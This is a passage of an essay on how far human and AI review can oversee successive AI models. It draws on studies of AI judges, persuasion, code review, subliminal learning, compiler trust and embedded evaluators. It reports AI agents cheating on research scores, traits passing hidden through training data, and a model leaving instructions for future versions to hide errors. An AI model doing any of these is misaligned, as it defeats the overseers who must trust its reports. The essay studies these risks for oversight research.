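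Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

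The bias extended beyond models from the same family, so a laboratory can't avoid it just by choosing a judge from another company. Across 130 models, the researchers also found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. These models are now old, and the study can't show whether similarity itself causes the higher marks. But if the trend has continued, a committee that switches to a more capable judge will get fewer errors, and a larger share of them will be errors that the model under review also makes.

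AI reviewers of scientific papers also tend to make the same criticisms as one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Two reviewers can agree because both are right, and 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. The results suggest that adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is useful, but that adding a second or third helps less.

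### People who judge with AI help

Early experiments with human judges mostly compared consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions, with debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that studies from 2023 and 2024 found judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

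More recent results are mixed. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that a person who consulted a model did better on two tests than either the person or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that looked for this advantage on subjects where the participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. The second study used more committed participants and let them check the model's claims on the internet. The groups given the assistance being tested did not do better overall in either study. A person therefore doesn't necessarily improve a composite overseer whose model is already very accurate.

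*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people judge factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately than consultancy did. The gain was largest, at 15.2%, among people who held mainstream beliefs about the disease. The study also tested language models as judges, with each model playing a person with a particular background and beliefs. With debate, these models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The researchers could make this comparison only because they knew which claims were true, which limits its use as a reason for a laboratory to replace its human judges.

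*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries and controlled for the possibility that judges already knew the answers. People corrected their judgments through debate, but AI judges weaker than the debaters did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about weak judges in a different task, where the judge scored a stronger model's answer for use in training while a critic argued about that answer. The results needn't conflict, but a laboratory shouldn't assume that a form of debate that works for its human reviewers will still work when a model replaces them.

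People's opinions of AI help are easier to measure than its accuracy. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey about AI-written reviews at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. The survey can't show whether those changes were improvements, or how often a review influenced someone who didn't notice.

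### When the system under review is more persuasive

Reviewers who question a model about its behaviour may get a convincing explanation, whether or not it is true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a conversation unrelated to politics.

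The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they remained 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations about three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

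The AI systems could write far more in the same time. When the researchers limited one to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This suggests that a long, detailed defence of a model may make a review committee more confident without giving it better reasons to be.

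The participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy, so the experiments don't show that AI could mislead an expert with a week to check a transcript. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later. But that may not help a committee much, because the persuasion has to last only until the committee approves the release. Staff who work with a model every day also give it many more opportunities to persuade them than a single conversation of about 14 minutes does.

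### When there is too much to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

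The company reached its target in ten months. By then, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. AI was now writing around 90% of the pull requests, so one AI system was often reviewing another's work.

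The target was for output, but within months it had also changed the composite overseer. The new overseer may have been good enough. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss some defects and any code that has become harder to maintain. People reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the changes.

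A laboratory that reviews models would face similar pressure if AI sped up its researchers but the number of human reviewers stayed about the same. It may also be unable to undo a bad release.

### Research without an answer key

Judging research is difficult even when no AI is involved. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite these results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* as a reason not to judge AI research by whether a conference accepts it.

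They instead found better-informed judges. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who had written the original papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A different model failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

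The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches, but AI reviewers agreed with them about the papers' quality. The agents had asked for AI reviews during the work, and none of the dozens of rounds ended in an acceptance. These reviews raised many of the same problems that the human graders later found, so AI help would have steered a less expert judge toward the right conclusion. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats to their findings.

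Kirgis and colleagues could rely on their graders because the graders had spent months answering the same questions. But a committee assessing a new model's work on an unsolved safety problem can't find graders who have already solved it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) avoided this difficulty by choosing problems with published tests. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in other models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests without reducing the model's general capabilities.

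To check the results, the researchers kept one further test for each failure secret from the agents, and the leading method improved scores on all ten. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to reveal such behaviour.

Other safeguards were meant to prevent and detect cheating by the agents. Before each training run, the agent had to explain its method in a short paper that it couldn't later change, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. After the runs, another monitor searched the records of 1,601 methods, and a full review confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. None of the cheating affected the reported methods.

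Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, monitored the code, and did the final review of suspected cheating. Given what Goel and colleagues found, it might overlook the same problems when checking the work as when doing it. The secret tests are a stronger safeguard because they don't depend on a monitor noticing anything.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't equal, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how well they worked.

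A smaller experiment is closer to the case of a model helping to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. After about 60 hours, it had found data that brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% that the released version reached after Anthropic's full training. However, Petri supplied both the scores Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the final score. The main study's results are more convincing because it used Petri as a separate test.

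Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that safety assessments can't avoid this kind of research. Someone has to decide what behaviour in tests implies about behaviour in real use, and how strongly several results support a conclusion when they rest on the same assumptions. People are unreliable at such judgments. In many sciences, later experiments expose the mistakes, but here a mistake could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the error.

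Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research, even without deliberate deception. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers won't know to look for.

Their argument includes a version of weak relocation. They say that if the next model will also do safety research, an assessment of it must estimate both whether it is secretly pursuing its own goals and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the model after it. Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging about the parts of that research that tests can score, but they don't settle the second question.

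### Traits that pass through training data

Reviewers can also examine the data one model produces for training another and still miss what the second model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued lists of numbers, and then trained a student model on those numbers. The lists never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes acquired the obsession.

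*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that removing examples whose meaning relates to a harmful trait is not enough to keep the trait from passing to the student model. Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. It remained far less accurate than the teacher, but a student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers didn't improve at all.

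Suppose Model 2 in the invented laboratory had also written harmless-looking exercises for training Model 3. Even if the reviewers had read every exercise and found nothing wrong, Model 3 might still have picked up Model 2's habit of deleting failed attempts. Sonnet 5's data for Opus 4.8 probably carried less of this risk, because the winning set consisted of about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets.

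Researchers disagree about how closely related two models have to be for traits to transfer between them. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models built from different base models, which are the models developers train further for particular uses. Two later studies had similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between a Qwen model and an OLMo model and concluded that they didn't transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, skill at counting letters also didn't transfer to a student with a different base model.

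*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer doesn't require the models to share their starting weights, early training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used models that hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants, which may explain part of the difference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains them for customers, so that result can't settle whether LoRA is responsible.

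Even on the narrower view, a laboratory has reason for concern if it builds several versions of a model from the same base and lets one write training data for another. Specialised tools may find what human readers miss. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that can identify which part of an otherwise harmless dataset carries a hidden trait. Another method compares several datasets for the same task. If only a few of them carry a trait, the method can stop it from showing in a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning the trait from any one dataset.

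A laboratory can also examine the student directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified hidden traits from how training changed the student's weights, without access to the training data. The method compares those changes with patterns in the base model that correspond to particular words. This works for detecting a fondness for owls, but it may be less useful for detecting a tendency to accept polite excuses, which no single word describes.

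## When moving a trust problem makes it smaller

Even if human checks only move the problem of trusting successors to the overseer, they can be worthwhile because the overseer may be easier to trust than the model. Computer scientists have moved trust problems in a similar way with compilers and proof checkers, which people rely on to build or judge other programs.

### Compilers that build compilers

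Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, the machine code that a computer runs. Since a compiler is also a program, its makers usually build each new version by running its source code through an older compiler, often its own previous version. In that case, each version is a successor that its predecessor built.

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture, made it widely known that reading a compiler's source code isn't enough to tell whether the compiler is trustworthy. The older compiler used to build it may have added malicious instructions that appear nowhere in the source code, and the new compiler may add them to the next version. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described this danger ten years earlier in a security review of the Multics operating system. Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust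 the people who wrote the software, which moves the problem from programs to people.

David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a better move from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose people use version 5 of a compiler, and its makers say they built it by compiling version 5's source code with version 4. A tester has the source code of both versions, and also an unrelated compiler, T, for the same language. The test has three steps:

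1. Compile the source code of version 4 with T. Call the resulting program X.
2. Compile the source code of version 5 with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y, bit for bit, with the version 5 that people use.

X's machine code will almost certainly differ from version 4's, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But X and an uncorrupted version 4 come from the same source code, so they should do the same job, just as two compilers can turn "print 2 + 2" into different programs that both print 4. That job is compiling, so they should produce identical output from the source code of version 5. If version 4 added something extra to version 5, Y won't contain it and the comparison will fail.

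Repeating the makers' original process would not reveal the corruption, since the same corrupted compiler would add it again. Wheeler still recommends repeating it first, because many organisations don't record enough detail to reproduce their own executables, and his test can't work without that detail.

A match proves that version 5's executable corresponds to its source code, provided that T interprets the language as version 4's source code requires, the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and nothing hidden in T affects this particular result. A match doesn't prove that the source code is harmless, so people still have to read it, but that is far easier than reading machine code. A mismatch means that at least one assumption failed, perhaps because of an attack or an ordinary bug. Wheeler ran the test on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC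 and a small one that somebody had deliberately corrupted.

T might also share a fault with the compiler it checks. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by different people to the same specification fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler accepts that his test would miss an error that both compilers make in the same way. But he thinks both are very unlikely to contain the same hidden, self-copying attack by accident, because writing one takes skill and intent.

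Wheeler argues that building every new version with T instead of version 4 would have "merely moved the trusting trust attack to a different location", because everything would then depend on protecting T. Suppose each compiler has a 2% chance of being corrupt. Relying on T instead of version 4 leaves the risk at 2%. If T is used to check version 4, an attack goes unnoticed only when both are corrupt. The chance of that is 0.04% (2% × 2%) if the two risks are independent, but 1% if T is corrupt in half the cases where version 4 is.

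### Proof checkers with a small kernel

Fallenstein wanted computers to check proofs about self-modifying AIs, but a proof checker can have bugs too. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison recalls an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem. The supposed solution turned out to be the result of a bug in the prover.

HOL Light is a program that helps people construct and check proofs. It contains many tools for finding proofs, but only its kernel, about 400 lines of code, can create a theorem. Every tool must use the kernel for each basic step. A faulty tool may fail to find a proof, but it can't turn a falsehood into a theorem as long as the kernel is correct. People can therefore add tools without trusting each one. Other provers achieve something similar by writing out the whole proof for a much simpler program to check.

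Harrison wanted to verify the kernel as well, and he used HOL Light to do it. By Gödel's theorem, HOL Light's logic, HOL, can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Harrison therefore proved two nearby results, where Con(S) means "S is consistent":

- HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)
- HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞)

The axiom I asserts that there is a collection larger than any that HOL can prove to exist. HOL − ∞ is HOL without its axiom that infinitely many objects exist. In both results, the system used for the proof is stronger than the one it verifies. Someone who doubted HOL's axioms would learn little from either result, because both proofs assume those axioms.

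But Harrison was mainly worried about the code. Almost all past bugs in the code of HOL provers involved renaming variables. For example, for every whole number x, some y is greater than x. Carelessly substituting y for x turns this into the false statement that some y is greater than itself. Such a bug produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so even the proof about the weaker system is good evidence that the kernel has no such bug.

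A bug in HOL Light could in principle have produced a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed would show up in this particular proof. He also points out that HOL Light can export its proofs for checking in Isabelle, a prover with a similar logic but a very different internal design. Isabelle serves the same purpose here as Wheeler's second compiler.

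Harrison's proof left out the rules for introducing definitions and used a simplified model of the programming language. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, later added those rules and verified a working version of the kernel. Kumar (2016) combined a verified compiler with a verified prover kernel designed to run on it. Anyone relying on the result still has to trust the hardware and whatever checked the proofs, but these are much less likely to be wrong than a large unverified prover.

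### Changes that carry their own proofs

The kernel in HOL Light stays the same while people add tools around it. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the same approach to programs that rewrite themselves. A proposer, which may be a language model, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. A gate, ideally a small mechanical checker, accepts the change only if the evidence meets a set policy, so nobody has to trust the proposer.

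Amin demonstrates this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its policy is that a change may add behaviour but must preserve existing results. The gate admits a change that makes a number at the front of a list multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. It does so because a formal proof shows that (+ 1 2) and everything else that worked before still gives the same result. It rejects a change that would double every numerical answer, because no such proof exists. Changing the policy requires approval from a gate one level up. Each level leaves the choice of policy to the level above, while a small kernel that people can examine checks the proofs.

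This would be difficult to apply to a language model. A new model is supposed to correct the old one's mistakes, and a policy of preserving existing results would keep them, so someone would have to specify which behaviour to preserve. Amin also leaves open whether some self-modifying systems are inherently incompatible with some gates.

### What makes a move worthwhile

In these cases the new object of trust is better than the old one in at least one of four ways. It may be smaller, as HOL Light's kernel is smaller than the whole prover. People may understand it better, as they understand source code better than machine code. It may be easier to test. Or it may be independent of what it checks, like Wheeler's second compiler. It can still have flaws. Wheeler's second compiler can be slow, or even contain malicious code, as long as nothing in it affects the comparison.

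A release committee with its AI tools meets these standards only moderately well. It isn't small, and it becomes less independent the more it relies on the models it judges. But people have long experience of how other people judge and where they go wrong, and colleagues can test a reviewer by planting faults for her to find.

A laboratory could make the trusted part smaller by copying the design of HOL Light. Models could look for faults by any method, but the staff would accept a report only after reproducing the fault themselves, so a careless or dishonest model could waste their time but not convince them of a fault that doesn't exist. This doesn't work for reports that a model is safe, because a model that claims to have searched 40,000 transcripts and found nothing gives the staff nothing to reproduce. They would have to test the search itself, perhaps by hiding known faults among the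 transcripts.

An earlier model is easier to test in this way than the new one it reviews. If it stays fixed, the staff can measure once how many planted faults it catches, and the result remains useful as long as new faults resemble the planted ones. They will also have months of experience with it. But any difference in size is of little use, and researchers can't fully interpret the earlier model either. It is even less independent if it comes from the same developer and similar training data. Using it is like choosing an older version of the same compiler to serve as T, which helps only if the fault arose after that version.

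A model from another company would be closer to an unrelated compiler. But models from different developers can still share faults. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests of each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that both companies' models were to some degree sycophantic, meaning too eager to please.

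A shared fault matters more if something is trying to exploit it. Christiano writes in his essay on Arbital that bugs are most dangerous when an adversary searches for improbable cases, and he thinks AI design generally has no adversary. That assumption may no longer be safe. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found a model in training leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Even if later versions would not have followed them, these instructions are closer to Thompson's corrupted compiler than to an ordinary bug.

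### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

Outside evaluators could supply some of the independence that earlier models lack. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for placing them inside AI laboratories. As thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model just before release isn't enough, because a misaligned model might already have tried to "poison its successor" while the company was using it internally.

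The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that in early October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones.

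Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

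OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
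| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Two of these assessments bear directly on trust in successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers, among other topics, whether models try to subvert the alignment of their successors. Transluce examines OpenAI's alignment tests, which are part of the overseer because OpenAI uses them to judge new models.

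Because the assessments are narrow, a reader who wants to know whether Apollo's four claims hold only has to trust six people on four questions, which is easier than trusting OpenAI about everything. But thezvi points out that no assessor will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

Readers will also be able to see some of the assessments' weaknesses. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Wheeler's proofs are similarly useful because they list the assumptions on which a match depends.

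The assessors' methods are harder to vouch for. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, who thinks it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside a test's specific settings. An honest evaluator with full access would have the same difficulty. OpenAI could learn how much its assessors miss by giving them some models with deliberate faults, as long as the assessors didn't know which ones.

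Critics have focused on independence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

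One way to apply Wheeler's test is to ask which of these restrictions could change a verdict. OpenAI's choice of interviewees could badly distort an account of how an incident happened. It has less effect on what Apollo learns by putting its own questions to a model, though OpenAI also decides which models Apollo can question. Accenture's other business with Anthropic could affect any judgment where a milder conclusion would be easier to defend.

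Evaluators also use AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the outside investigation that followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". This made the investigators a composite overseer too. If evaluators use a laboratory's newest models for this work, the laboratory's releases will also change the evaluators.

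Evaluators can protect part of their independence by keeping their tests secret. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement under which Google can't see an outside evaluator's test prompts. Wheeler similarly suggested keeping a second compiler secret, since an attacker would find it very hard to prepare for it. Secret prompts prevent a developer from training a model to pass them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

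### Exact specifications and human aims

One could object that these comparisons with computing fail on the most important point. A compiler's job is specified exactly, and a single wrong bit is enough to fail Wheeler's test, but nobody has specified what people want from an AI nearly as precisely. Two reviewers who each approved 95% of models at random would agree more than 90% of the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a match between two long executables.

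The problem arises even in computing, where a prover with a perfect kernel can still prove a theorem about the wrong thing. In his 2006 talk on *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison says that mistakes in specifying and modelling a problem are more likely than bugs in a prover.

Moving a trust problem can help even without a complete specification of what people want. Wheeler's test answers an exact question, whether a compiler's executable corresponds to its source code, and leaves people to judge whether the source code is acceptable. Overseers can divide their problem in the same way. Even if they can't define "safe", they can define precisely what counts as a monitor catching a planted fault or a model deleting a log. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around safety claims that evaluators can verify or falsify.

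People have much more left to judge with an AI than with a compiler. After Wheeler's test, they can read the compiler's source code. A language model has no readable text that sets out its goals, so after checking many narrow claims, people must still decide whether those claims together show that the model is safe. They may also have to decide how much a failed search shows. Apollo could refute the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use by finding one clear case. If its team finds none, readers will have to judge how likely six people were to find one in four months with the evidence OpenAI let them see.
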